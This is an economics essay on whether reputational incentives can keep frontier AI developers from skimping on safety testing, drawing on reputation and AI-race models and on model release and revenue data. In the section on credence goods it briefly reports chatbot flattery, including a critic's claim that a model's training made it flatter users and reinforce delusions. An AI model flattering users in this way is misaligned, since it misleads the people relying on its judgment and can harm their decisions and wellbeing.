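# Can reputation keep frontier AI developers careful when their products change constantly?

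## What reputation is supposed to do, and what AI developers sell

A seller's reputation is what other people expect of it because of how it has behaved before. Economists treat it as a kind of asset because customers who trust a firm pay it more, or come back without checking, and the firm can expect that extra profit (its reputational rent) for as long as the trust lasts. A firm that cheats may make money today, but it loses the rent if its customers find out. The prospect of that loss is supposed to keep sellers honest where no inspector is watching and no contract could list every duty.

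The sellers here are frontier developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Suppose one of them has a new model nearly ready and can release it next month after limited testing, or three months later after full testing. If the model's known risks call for full testing, the early release is an unsafe release. If buyers also believe the company did the full testing, it is skimping, which means it saves time or money by providing less safety than buyers think they are getting.

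Shipping early brings sales sooner and may keep customers from switching to a rival. The company has to weigh that gain against the expected loss, which is the chance that something goes wrong and somebody traces it to the missing tests (the discovery probability) multiplied by the profit the company would lose once people knew. Concern for its reputation holds the company back only if the expected loss is bigger than the gain.

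Courts and regulators can also penalize a firm. Under legal liability, a court orders a firm to compensate someone who has proved harm, and under regulation, a public authority fines or stops a firm that has broken a rule. Reputation works without courts or regulators, through people who are free to deal with the firm and decide not to.

### What buyers can judge and what they cannot

Customers can punish a seller only for problems they notice. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished the qualities of a product that a buyer can check before paying from those that show up in use. Clothes are the stock example of what economists call search goods, because the buyer can look them over in the shop. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Reputation is most likely to work for experience goods, since a disappointed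 customer knows which seller to avoid next time.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after the purchase. Its typical example was repair work, since a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), collects some signs that buyers of such goods get services they don't need. In one Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. A US government survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

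Those are cases of selling too much. Skimping on safety is closer to what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment, where the customer needs the thorough job and gets the cheap one. In their account, the undertreated customer finds that the car still doesn't run, whereas a model may run perfectly well for months after its developer skipped half the safety tests.

An AI model combines all these types of goods. A buyer can compare prices before signing up and learn within a week whether the model is useful. How a failure fits this scheme depends especially on who sees it and who is harmed by it.

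Bad code is the easy case for reputation. When a programmer asks for a function and it crashes, the buyer sees the fault and suffers from it, usually on the same day. Much the same is true when an agent (a model that acts on a customer's systems by itself) deletes the wrong files. But a security hole in working code can go unnoticed until an intruder finds it, and by then the people harmed may be the buyer's own customers.

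Flattery is harder to catch. Someone whose weak business plan wins warm praise from a chatbot goes away pleased, and if the business fails, they can blame many other things. Flattery may even make some users loyal to a model. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, a model from 2024, users who admired it campaigned to keep it. Terre, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, argued that the model's training had made it prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign itself was evidence of the problem.

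Poor medical advice can also go unnoticed because illnesses get better and worse by themselves, so a patient often cannot connect the outcome with the advice. These are not fringe uses. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and a larger share, at most a quarter, used them for medical advice. In all these cases the user bears the harm but cannot see it clearly, which makes the advice a credence good.

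A model can also cause harm by helping an attacker write malicious software. The attacker, who bought the product, gets what they wanted and has no complaint. The victims never bought it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Strict safeguards would, if anything, send the attacker to a competitor.

Such buyers can bring in significant revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this share for customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, and said that tighter enforcement could affect growth. Dangerous users probably account for a smaller share, since a breach of commercial terms may not endanger anyone. Still, a developer that turns them away loses sales that a purely commercial reputation would not necessarily bring back.

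### How long a model stays current

Reputation also takes time to form, and the products are short-lived. Turnover, the rate at which a developer replaces one model with the next, was already high in 2025 and rose further in 2026.

endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, gives release dates for OpenAI's models. Leaving out smaller and specialised versions, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with seven further models in the 467 days between 7 August 2025 and 17 November 2026. That is one about every 67 days. For Anthropic the dates take a little inference. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest day on which each current model might retire, and these days appear to be first anniversaries of release. On that reading the company brought out five versions of Claude Opus between 5 February and 22 September 2026, at intervals averaging 57 days. Google's dates come from Google's *Gemini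 deprecations*, from the release notes that Google publishes for programmers, and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the most recent ones.

| Model | Released | Successor | Days as newest | End of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | 1 Apr 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | No date yet |
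| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | No date yet |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | 5 Feb 2027 or later |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | Opus 5.5, 22 Sep 2026 | 60 | 24 Jul 2027 or later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 18 Nov 2025 | 154 | 1 Dec 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | 9 Mar 2026 |
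| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 Nov 2026 | 28 | 15 Dec 2026 |

A model is now the newest in its line for roughly two months, but it usually stays on sale much longer. GPT-5 will have been available for sixteen months when it shuts down. Some models are withdrawn much sooner. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced in October as its most capable model, will have been available for nine weeks.

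The three extra months of testing considered at the start are longer than most of these models spent as the newest of their line. A developer that waits may therefore miss the whole period in which the model would have led its range, and its next model could be ready before the tests are done. By contrast, a fault that takes six months to surface will probably do so in a model that the company no longer promotes. The company can then answer that the current model is different, which may be true. Both OpenAI and Anthropic explain retirements partly by the arrival of "safer and more capable" models, and quick replacement does get repairs to customers fast.

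Customers have limited say in the timing. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for its general models and three for specialised versions, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Google also sets two weeks for previews, but on 26 February 2026 it gave only eleven days' notice that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would close on 9 March. Users objected in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). One preferred the old model for writing scenarios, and another said their app kept timing out after the switch.

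From 15 December, Google will send requests for Argon to Carbon. The customer's software will keep running, but on a model the customer may never have tried. What the customer learned about Argon's faults will be useful mainly as a hint about how Google builds models.

### Who pays, and how easily they can leave

If models come and go, the company's relationship with its customers is what lasts. Anthropic's finances show how loose that relationship can be under its contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from the filing for the company's share sale. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, of which about $13.1 billion, or 80%, came from businesses paying for what they used. Many of the contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with limited notice or none.

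Anthropic has tried to keep customers by offering discounts for multi-year deals with a fixed minimum. By the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Sacra, a data vendor, reports that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times computing costs of $9.863 billion, or about $17 billion. At that rate, the contracted revenue was equal to about two months of sales. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and noted that more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year.

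These seem to be good conditions for reputation to work. A large customer that loses trust in Anthropic can stop paying almost at once. Serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, so most of each dollar of lost revenue would come out of profit. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing, and it must pay much of that however little its customers use.

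But a customer who can leave over safety can also leave for any other reason. At the third-quarter rate, every 1% of sales that moved to a rival for three months would cost about $170 million. A developer that held back a model for testing would risk losing existing customers now, while the penalty for skimping on testing is uncertain and comes later. The contract terms make both delay and skimping more expensive, and which becomes more expensive depends on what customers watch.

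Businesses focused much of their attention in 2026 on what AI cost them. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies realizing how much they were spending on Claude, and cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 firms in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of under 10%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advised clients to resist long contracts to avoid lock-in. Clients who follow that advice can still leave a developer after a safety failure, though Forrester gave it because of cost.

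### The audiences that can punish a developer

Business buyers have the most direct influence on Anthropic because they supply most of its revenue. Consumers matter more to a company with a mass-market product. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer used Claude. They also found that about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, with Democrats more doubtful than Republicans. Chatbot use has still grown substantially. Many people evidently use the industry's products despite distrusting it, so low trust reported in a poll is not by itself a punishment.

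Investors can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and pay staff in stock. Anthropic's investors can do little else. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects against its stockholders' profits. This arrangement could protect managers from impatient shareholders when they delay a release for safety, but also from shareholders worried about the company's reputation when they release too early.

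Employees are a smaller audience, but some of them know which tests the company ran. They can turn down a job, quit, or talk about what they know. The State of AI reports that Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later resigned, describing the work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving. One resignation is little evidence of how many others feel the same, but it does show that a reputation for care can attract staff, who may then hold the company to it.

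Governments differ from the others on the list because they can give developers orders as well as stop buying from them. The effect of an order doesn't depend on whether buyers care. After a US government order against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might think twice before shipping its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. In that case, regulation rather than reputation would be deterring OpenAI.

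The penalties for a serious failure tend to occur together. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a serious failure by an AI agent could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to the trust of business customers. Only the last is strictly a matter of reputation. A fall in a developer's share price after an accident would reflect all five, so attributing the whole fall to lost trust would overstate what reputation can do.

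## Repeat-purchase models: when skimping costs more than it saves

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat of losing every customer may not deter a seller from cheating at all. In the market they describe, there are no courts or regulators, and no seller cares about honesty for its own sake. Customers can't judge quality before they pay, but they talk to each other, so a seller who cheats one of them this month will have no customers next month.

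Reputation fails to keep sellers careful when the price is too low. Competition tends to push prices down to the cost of production, and a seller who only covers costs loses nothing when customers leave. That seller can supply a shoddy product at the price of a good one, make a one-time profit, and move to another trade. Buyers can anticipate this, so they pay only for the minimum quality that they can check in advance, and the better product disappears from the market.

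Klein and Leffler argued that a price above cost can keep a seller honest. An honest seller earns the margin, or reputational rent, for as long as customers come back. A seller that cheats makes more on each sale, but only until customers find out. If the price is high enough, the steady margin is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compared the extra payment to "protection money" that buyers pay so that the seller keeps its promise.

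### How large the margin has to be

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out the size of this margin, and later published the argument as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let H be the cost of making the good version of a product, M the cost of the worst version a firm may sell, and i the interest rate for one period. An honest firm that charges p earns p − H now and in every later period, which is worth (p − H)(1 + i)/i today. A firm that cheats earns p − M once and leaves the market. The two are equal when

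p = H + i(H − M).

Suppose the good version costs 100, the worst version costs 60, and the interest rate is 5%. The price then has to be 102. A margin of 2 can offset a saving of 40 because the honest firm collects it indefinitely. That stream is worth 42 today, the same amount a cheat would make by selling the worst version at 102.

In Shapiro's model, new firms can't compete that margin away because buyers don't yet trust them. A newcomer has to sell the good version at the price of the worst one until it has proved itself. This costs it 40, and the later margin of 2 per period is a 5% return on that investment. Over its whole life the firm does no better than if it had lent the money out, but at any given moment it has 42 to lose.

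A margin of 2 is enough only because buyers notice cheating after one period. If quality takes four periods to show, the price has to rise to 108.6. If buyers have only a 5% chance of seeing the true quality in any one period, the price has to be 140. Shapiro gave safety features as his example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase. A related article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982), made the general point that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag.

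Buyers may well refuse to pay 140 for a difference they can't see. Klein and Leffler noted that the necessary margin can exceed what the better quality is worth to customers, and then firms supply only the minimum. If the law raises the cost of the worst permitted version from 60 to 80, a cheat has less to gain, so the hard-to-see product needs a margin of 20 instead of 40. Safety rules can therefore reduce the margin needed for reputation to sustain care above the level they require.

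An AI developer can have a lot to lose even if it isn't profitable. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Allen (1984) described markets where firms make no profit because the price equals average cost, but the price is still higher than the cost of producing one more unit. AI fits this pattern, since training a model costs the same however many people use it, while serving customers costs only a small part of what Anthropic charges them.

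A firm also has something to lose when it has spent money it can't get back. In Klein and Leffler's account, advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop act as collateral, because they are worth little to a firm that has lost its customers. Anthropic's large cloud computing commitments act as collateral only to the extent that the company couldn't resell the capacity or use it for something else.

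### The condition for one unsafe release

We can use the same reasoning to work out when a single unsafe release is profitable. Suppose a developer saves an amount c by skipping part of the testing. This saving includes wages and computing time, but probably comes mainly from sales the developer would have missed by shipping later. With probability q, someone discovers the skimping after L quarters and traces it to the developer, which then permanently loses a share s of its quarterly reputational rent r.

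Rent that arrives next quarter is worth less than rent today, so each quarter's wait multiplies its value by a factor δ, which is below 1. Part of the reason is ordinary discounting. The other part is the chance that the company will no longer be earning rents by then, perhaps because a rival has overtaken it. A loss of s·r that starts in quarter L and never ends is therefore worth

s·r·(δ^L + δ^(L+1) + …) = s·r·δ^L/(1 − δ).

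Multiplying by the discovery probability gives the expected loss. Fear for its reputation deters the company if

c ≤ q·s·δ^L·r/(1 − δ).

The numbers below are hypothetical. The quarterly rent is 100, discovery takes four quarters, and the company then loses a fifth of its rent. The last column shows how likely discovery would have to be to deter a company that could save 20 by skimping.

| δ | Expected loss if q = 0.05 | Expected loss if q = 0.9 | q needed to deter a saving of 20 |
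|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16.3 | 293.2 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 36.9 | 49% |

With a 5% chance of discovery, the company skimps in both rows. The expected loss is about two weeks' rent when δ is 0.95 and less than two days' rent when δ is 0.8. The eightfold difference has two causes. A permanent stream of rent is worth 20 quarters' income at the higher δ but only 5 at the lower one, and the year's wait before discovery then reduces the loss by about a fifth at the higher δ and three-fifths at the lower one.

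Raising q to 0.9 multiplies the expected loss by 18, and the company tests properly in both rows. A q of 0.9 is roughly right for faults that customers see for themselves, such as code that crashes. Customers would normally notice these within days, and the shorter lag would make the expected loss larger still. For harms that buyers cannot see or do not bear, q may be near zero, and then the expected loss is small even for a very patient company.

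The formula assumes that customers never return, which makes reputation look more effective than it would be if they did. If they come back after a year, the expected loss at q = 0.05 falls from 16.3 to 3.0 for the company with the higher δ, and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the other. The drop is larger for the company with the more secure future because its losses would otherwise last longer.

Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler pointed out that a firm whose demand is growing needs a smaller margin to stay honest, because it has more future business to lose. If rents grow by 10% a quarter, the expected loss at δ = 0.8 rises from 2.0 to 5.0. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twice its quarterly average for the first half, so the effect could be substantial while such growth lasts.

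### Which inputs are known

Company accounts provide only part of the information the condition requires. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $6.9 billion of revenue per quarter left after the cost of serving customers. This is an upper limit on r for the period, because the company has to pay for research and staff out of it, and many customers presumably buy Claude because it does their work well, regardless of how careful they think the company is. If the whole margin depended on trust, the expected losses of 16.3 and 2.0 would be about $1.1 billion and $140 million.

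The saving c depends mostly on how many sales a delay would cost, which outsiders don't know and the company may not know either. On the same assumption about the margin, losing 1% of sales for one quarter costs 1 unit in the example. At δ = 0.8 and q = 0.05, a developer would profit from skimping if three months of extra testing cost it slightly more than 2% of its sales for that quarter. At δ = 0.95, the loss would have to be about 16%.

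δ depends on the discount rate and on the probability that the company keeps earning its rents, and the discount rate is easier to estimate. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a δ of 0.95 implies roughly a 90% chance that the company will still be earning its rents a year from now, and a δ of 0.8 implies about 45%. Balance sheets don't report this probability, and for a fast-growing company whose customers can leave at short notice, it could reasonably be anywhere between the two.

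The values of q and s in the example are guesses. One could estimate the lag L by counting the months in past cases, but the estimate would probably be too low, because the sample would include only failures that somebody eventually discovered.

Klein and Leffler also considered the case where everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm will cheat on that sale, since it has no later business to protect. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for quality then. The firm therefore gains nothing by being honest on the previous sale, so it cheats there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. No margin is high enough to prevent this. An uncertain end doesn't have this effect, so the firm can still have reason to maintain quality when δ includes a risk of failure.

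### How competition raises the gain from haste

Competition often favours safety, because customers want products that don't fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of AI accident, fierce competition should lead firms to spend considerably on safety, because safety work is hard to separate from improving the product. It also argues that the race for market dominance limits this spending, especially in startups under pressure to raise revenue quickly. As evidence that firms neglect catastrophic risks, it cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories don't establish how common the practice is, but they do show that skimping on tests sometimes becomes public, at least when employees or journalists take an interest.

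The article also suggests treating the people who run these companies as rational actors who believe that whoever wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) will decide humanity's fate. AGI here means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual work. For someone who believes this, the race has something like a known last period, after which customers' trust is worth very little.

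Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled such a race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

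When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. In a summary of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

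Reputation deters a careless firm by making it lose something that careful firms keep. A catastrophe that hurts everyone doesn't put careless firms at a disadvantage relative to careful ones, which is why the prospect of disaster does so little to restrain a developer in the model. Firms can race even when the public knows the risk, so the race doesn't depend on deceiving anybody.

In the same model, a firm that could convincingly commit to caution would lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. A reputation for care might serve as that commitment if rivals could verify it. But a firm that secretly broke its promise to slow down would gain from its rivals' restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who studied two firms facing a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities made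 it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace, although a high enough risk ruled out perpetual racing. That may not contradict the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms race at a loss only when there are more than a critical number of them.

### Releasing early or waiting for the tests

Most AI releases compete for a smaller prize than AGI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models when two competing firms would release AI products that might be unsafe. Each firm can release in the first of two periods or wait and test privately. Testing catches an unsafe product with some probability and never flags a safe one. If a firm releases an unsafe product, the product causes harm immediately, and the firm pays for part of the damage and can then withdraw it. A firm that releases a safe product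 early keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters.

Some illustrative numbers show how their condition works in the case where testing catches every unsafe product. Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 100 in liability. If the chance of an unsafe product is 55%, an early release loses 10 on average in the first period. Two firms acting together would therefore wait for the tests. Acting separately, each also considers the customers it could keep in the second period by having moved first. With both periods counted equally and a correlation of 0.5 between the firms' risks, the result depends on how much of the market the early firm keeps:

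- If it keeps 60%, moving first is worth 3.3, and both firms wait.
- If it keeps 90%, moving first is worth 13.1, and both release early whatever they expect the other to do.
- If it keeps 70%, moving first is worth 6.5, and the outcome depends on expectations. A firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. If both release, they split the market and with it the expected loss, so each loses only 5 and prefers to join in.

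Choi and colleagues attribute the race in the 70% case to a fear of missing out. They also found that firms are more tempted to release early when their two products are more alike. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete for the same customers.

In the Toulouse model, a firm whose product fails pays the liability, but customers don't hold the failure against its next product. Suppose a failure also lost the firm trust worth 30, scaled to its sales as the liability is. That would be just enough to make both firms wait, even in the 90% case. But 30 is enough only because every unsafe product in the model causes harm that everyone sees. If people discovered only one failure in twenty, the lost trust would have to be worth 600, or six periods of a monopolist's profit.

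Competition can also make firms too slow. When tests are weak and the two products have the same faults, each firm would like its rival to release first so that it can learn from what happens. Fewer firms may then release early than would maximize their joint profit. This matters less if frontier developers expect to keep many of the customers they win first. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why they might, including user-generated data, the use of better models to build their successors, and the difficulty of switching providers.

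### What rivals do to the rent and to customers' patience

Rivals can also reduce the rent that keeps a firm careful. In the older models, customers stop trusting a firm that charges less than the necessary price, because they conclude that it means to cheat. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, pointed out that rational customers needn't conclude this. Today's price doesn't change how much a firm saves by cheating on quality, and the firm stays honest because of the profit it expects later. It can therefore cut its price now, win customers who will stay, and still have reason to treat them well. Once all firms can do this, they compete away the rent that kept them honest.

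The argument depends on the new customers staying. If they would soon leave, the firm would do better to cheat them, so buyers would be right to distrust the low price and the margin would survive. Anthropic offers discounts for multi-year deals to win lasting customers, and price competition for such customers harms quality most in Kranton's model. Kranton suggested that industry associations could protect quality by setting standards and limiting entry, though customers would then pay higher prices.

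Customers can punish a firm more easily if they can switch to a competitor. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) begins with a monopolist that has a long record of good work. Its customers are so sure of its competence that they blame any bad result on bad luck. The firm has little to lose from a failure, so it slacks off, and its good record can't last.

When firms compete, customers judge each firm against its rivals as well as on its own reputation. In Hörner's basic model, careful firms can still produce bad results through bad luck, and customers see only their own results and can switch freely. In the equilibrium Hörner focuses on, a customer leaves after a single bad result because another firm with a perfect record is available at the same price. The only firms still operating are therefore those that have never disappointed a customer. This gives firms the strongest possible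 reason to be careful, but it also drives out careful firms that were unlucky. Hörner notes that in other equilibria, customers are more patient and stay with a firm after a bad result if it cuts its price enough.

In the deterrence condition, such exacting customers would raise s from 0.2 to 1 and make every expected loss five times as large. At δ = 0.8, the expected loss from the hard-to-discover fault would rise from 2.0 to about 10, still too little to deter a developer from skimping to save 20. For the visible fault, it would rise from 36.9 to about 184. Actual customers find switching harder, particularly once an AI agent has learned their habits and become part of their daily work. This difficulty helps the developer that released first keep its customers, even if that release turns out to be unsafe.

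## Models of a firm whose products keep changing

Most of the models so far describe a firm that sells the same product year after year. Frontier developers replace their newest AI model about every two months. Reputation therefore seems unable to keep them careful, because customers have to start learning again with each new model.

That conclusion depends on whether customers treat a failure as evidence about one AI model or about the company that made it, including how competent and careful its staff are. Economists call such lasting traits the firm's type. In several economic models, a firm whose type never changes eventually loses its reason to be careful, and some change within the firm can preserve that reason.

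### Why a permanent reputation stops working

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, modelled a firm that serves one customer after another. In a simple version, the firm is either committed or ordinary. A committed firm always works carefully, whatever the cost. An ordinary firm does whatever is most profitable, which at first may include imitating a committed one. Customers see only the results, which depend partly on luck, so careful work sometimes turns out badly and careless work often turns out well. In every equilibrium (a situation where nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour), customers of an ordinary firm eventually become almost certain that it is ordinary.

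To see why, suppose customers stayed unsure forever. The two types would have to produce the same pattern of results, so the ordinary firm would have to be as careful as the committed one. Customers would then be so sure of getting careful work that one more bad result would hardly change their minds. The ordinary firm could cut a corner and lose almost no business. It would do this again and again, and the accumulated results would show customers which type it was.

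A failure barely changes the opinion of a customer who is already nearly sure that a firm is careful. Suppose a careful firm fails a customer 10% of the time and a careless one 30%. After one failure, a customer who thought there was a 50% chance that the firm was careful will lower that to 25%, but one who started at 99% will lower it only to 97%. Hörner's monopolist slacked off because a failure would have done similarly little damage to its reputation.

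The noise in the results is essential, because if customers could see every time the firm cut corners, doing so once would expose it, and it could keep a good name forever by never cutting corners. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), a follow-up by the same economists, extends the analysis to cases where the firm can't observe what customers think of it.

These results concern the long run. Cripps and his co-authors accept that a patient firm can have strong reasons to be careful early on, while customers are still making up their minds about it. Frontier developers have sold chatbots to the public for only about four years, so they may well still be at that stage.

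### How change inside the firm keeps customers watching

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999) makes a similar argument about a manager whose ability nobody knows, including the manager. Output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers can't see effort, and they pay according to the output they expect, so the manager works hard today to look able tomorrow. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge ability, but the manager still can't relax, because they would take a drop in output as a sign of low ability.

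If a worker's ability never changes, each new result affects employers' estimate of it less than the one before. Suppose their first guess is as reliable as one period's output. The first result then makes up half of their new estimate, but after ten results, each makes up only one-eleventh. The worker's effort shrinks towards zero along with that share.

Holmstrom then let ability drift at random. Old results gradually go out of date, so employers never stop paying attention to new ones. In the long run, the manager's reward for a little more effort, as a fraction of what that effort is worth to the employer, is

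δ(1 − m)/(1 − δm),

where δ is again the value today of one unit of money next period, and m is the weight that employers keep on their old estimate when a new result arrives. Take δ = 0.95. If the random changes in ability have a hundredth of the variance of luck, m is about 0.90 and the manager receives 64% of the value of extra effort. If they vary as much as luck does, m is 0.38 and the share is 92%. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems*", fixed some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

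In a model by Mailath and Samuelson (2001), a competent firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one, although an able manager is worth something even without effort. Wolitzky (2024) explains the model in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of MIT lecture notes. In each period, the firm's type may change without customers seeing it, and the new type may be competent or inept. Inept firms never make an effort. If the cost of effort is low enough and the chance of a change is between zero and one, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always make an effort.

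The firm's incentive to make an effort disappears at either extreme. If its type changes every period, customers can't learn its present type from its record. If its type never changes, customers eventually become so sure of a good firm that it can safely stop making an effort. Customers can foresee this, so a good reputation has no value, and in the equilibria Wolitzky considers the firm makes no effort even at the start.

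The table applies this to the failure rates used above, which are 10% for competent firms that make an effort and 30% for inept ones. Half of the new types are competent. The percentages in the table are the probability customers assign to the firm being competent.

| Chance that the type changes each period | After a long run of good results | After one bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
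| 1% | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 56.1% | 39.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Of these cases, the firm loses the most from a bad result, 23 points, when the chance of a change is 10%. At 50% it loses 16 points, and it also recovers sooner because customers quickly stop relying on old results. So a firm can benefit when its customers worry that it might go bad, as long as they still think its past is relevant. Even then, if customers expect no effort, they pay the low price whatever the firm's record, and it has no reason to try.

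Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, showed that unseen changes in who runs a firm can also make reputation valuable after a bad record. Customers can never rule out that somebody better has taken over, so the firm can always start rebuilding its reputation. If the firm is patient enough, and such changes are rare but not too rare relative to its patience, it can expect to earn nearly as much as if it could commit to good work in advance.

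Unlike these changes, the launch of an AI model is announced by the company. Customers don't see the changes inside the company, such as when the people who ran the safety tests leave or managers shorten the schedule. Customers who treat every launch as the start of a new company are in the bottom row of the table, and those who think the company can never change are in the top row. Reputation can keep the company careful only if customers are somewhere in between, taking its old record seriously but continuing to check whether it still applies.

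### When a new version replaces the old one

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models changes in the product directly, and of all these models it comes closest to a developer that keeps releasing new versions. The product is either good or bad, and it stays that way until it becomes obsolete, which happens on average λ times a year. The firm's investment at that moment determines the probability that the next version will be good, from zero with no investment to one with full investment.

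Customers can't see the investment or the quality. They pay according to how likely they think the product is to be good, and that probability is the firm's reputation. If they were certain of the quality, they would pay 1 more a year for a good product than for a bad one.

Let c be the yearly cost of full investment, as a fraction of that premium, and let Δ be how much more the firm is worth with a good product than with a bad one when its reputation is the same. Over a short time dt, full investment costs c·dt. There is a probability λ·dt that a new version arrives during that time, and if it does, the investment makes it good instead of bad, which is worth Δ. The firm therefore invests when

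λΔ > c.

Today's customers pay the same for a good product as for a bad one with the same reputation, so Δ is positive only because customers may notice the difference later. A good version protects or gradually improves the firm's reputation until the firm replaces that version. In earlier models of this kind, a firm with a fixed type worked to persuade customers that it was the right type. In this model, the firm earns a good reputation by making a good product, and the benefit lasts for a while even if customers expect the firm to make less effort later.

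### Learning from successes and learning from failures

The value of a good product depends on how customers find out about its quality. Under good-news learning they learn from visible successes, and under bad-news learning from visible failures. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's examples of good news include an academic paper that becomes famous and a biotech trial that succeeds. Their examples of bad news include exploding computer batteries and malpractice suits against doctors.

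In the simplest good-news case, only a good product can have a breakthrough, and a breakthrough lifts the firm's reputation to the top. A firm already near the top has little to gain from another one, so it stops investing. Customers expect this, so its reputation falls until investing is worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

In the simplest bad-news case, only a bad product can break down, and a breakdown reduces the firm's reputation to zero. A firm with an excellent reputation keeps investing because it has the most to lose, while a firm with a poor one doesn't invest. Customers expect this, so after a breakdown a firm's reputation may never recover. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point to a study of eBay that fits this pattern. After negative feedback, sellers were more likely to receive further negative feedback and to leave the site.

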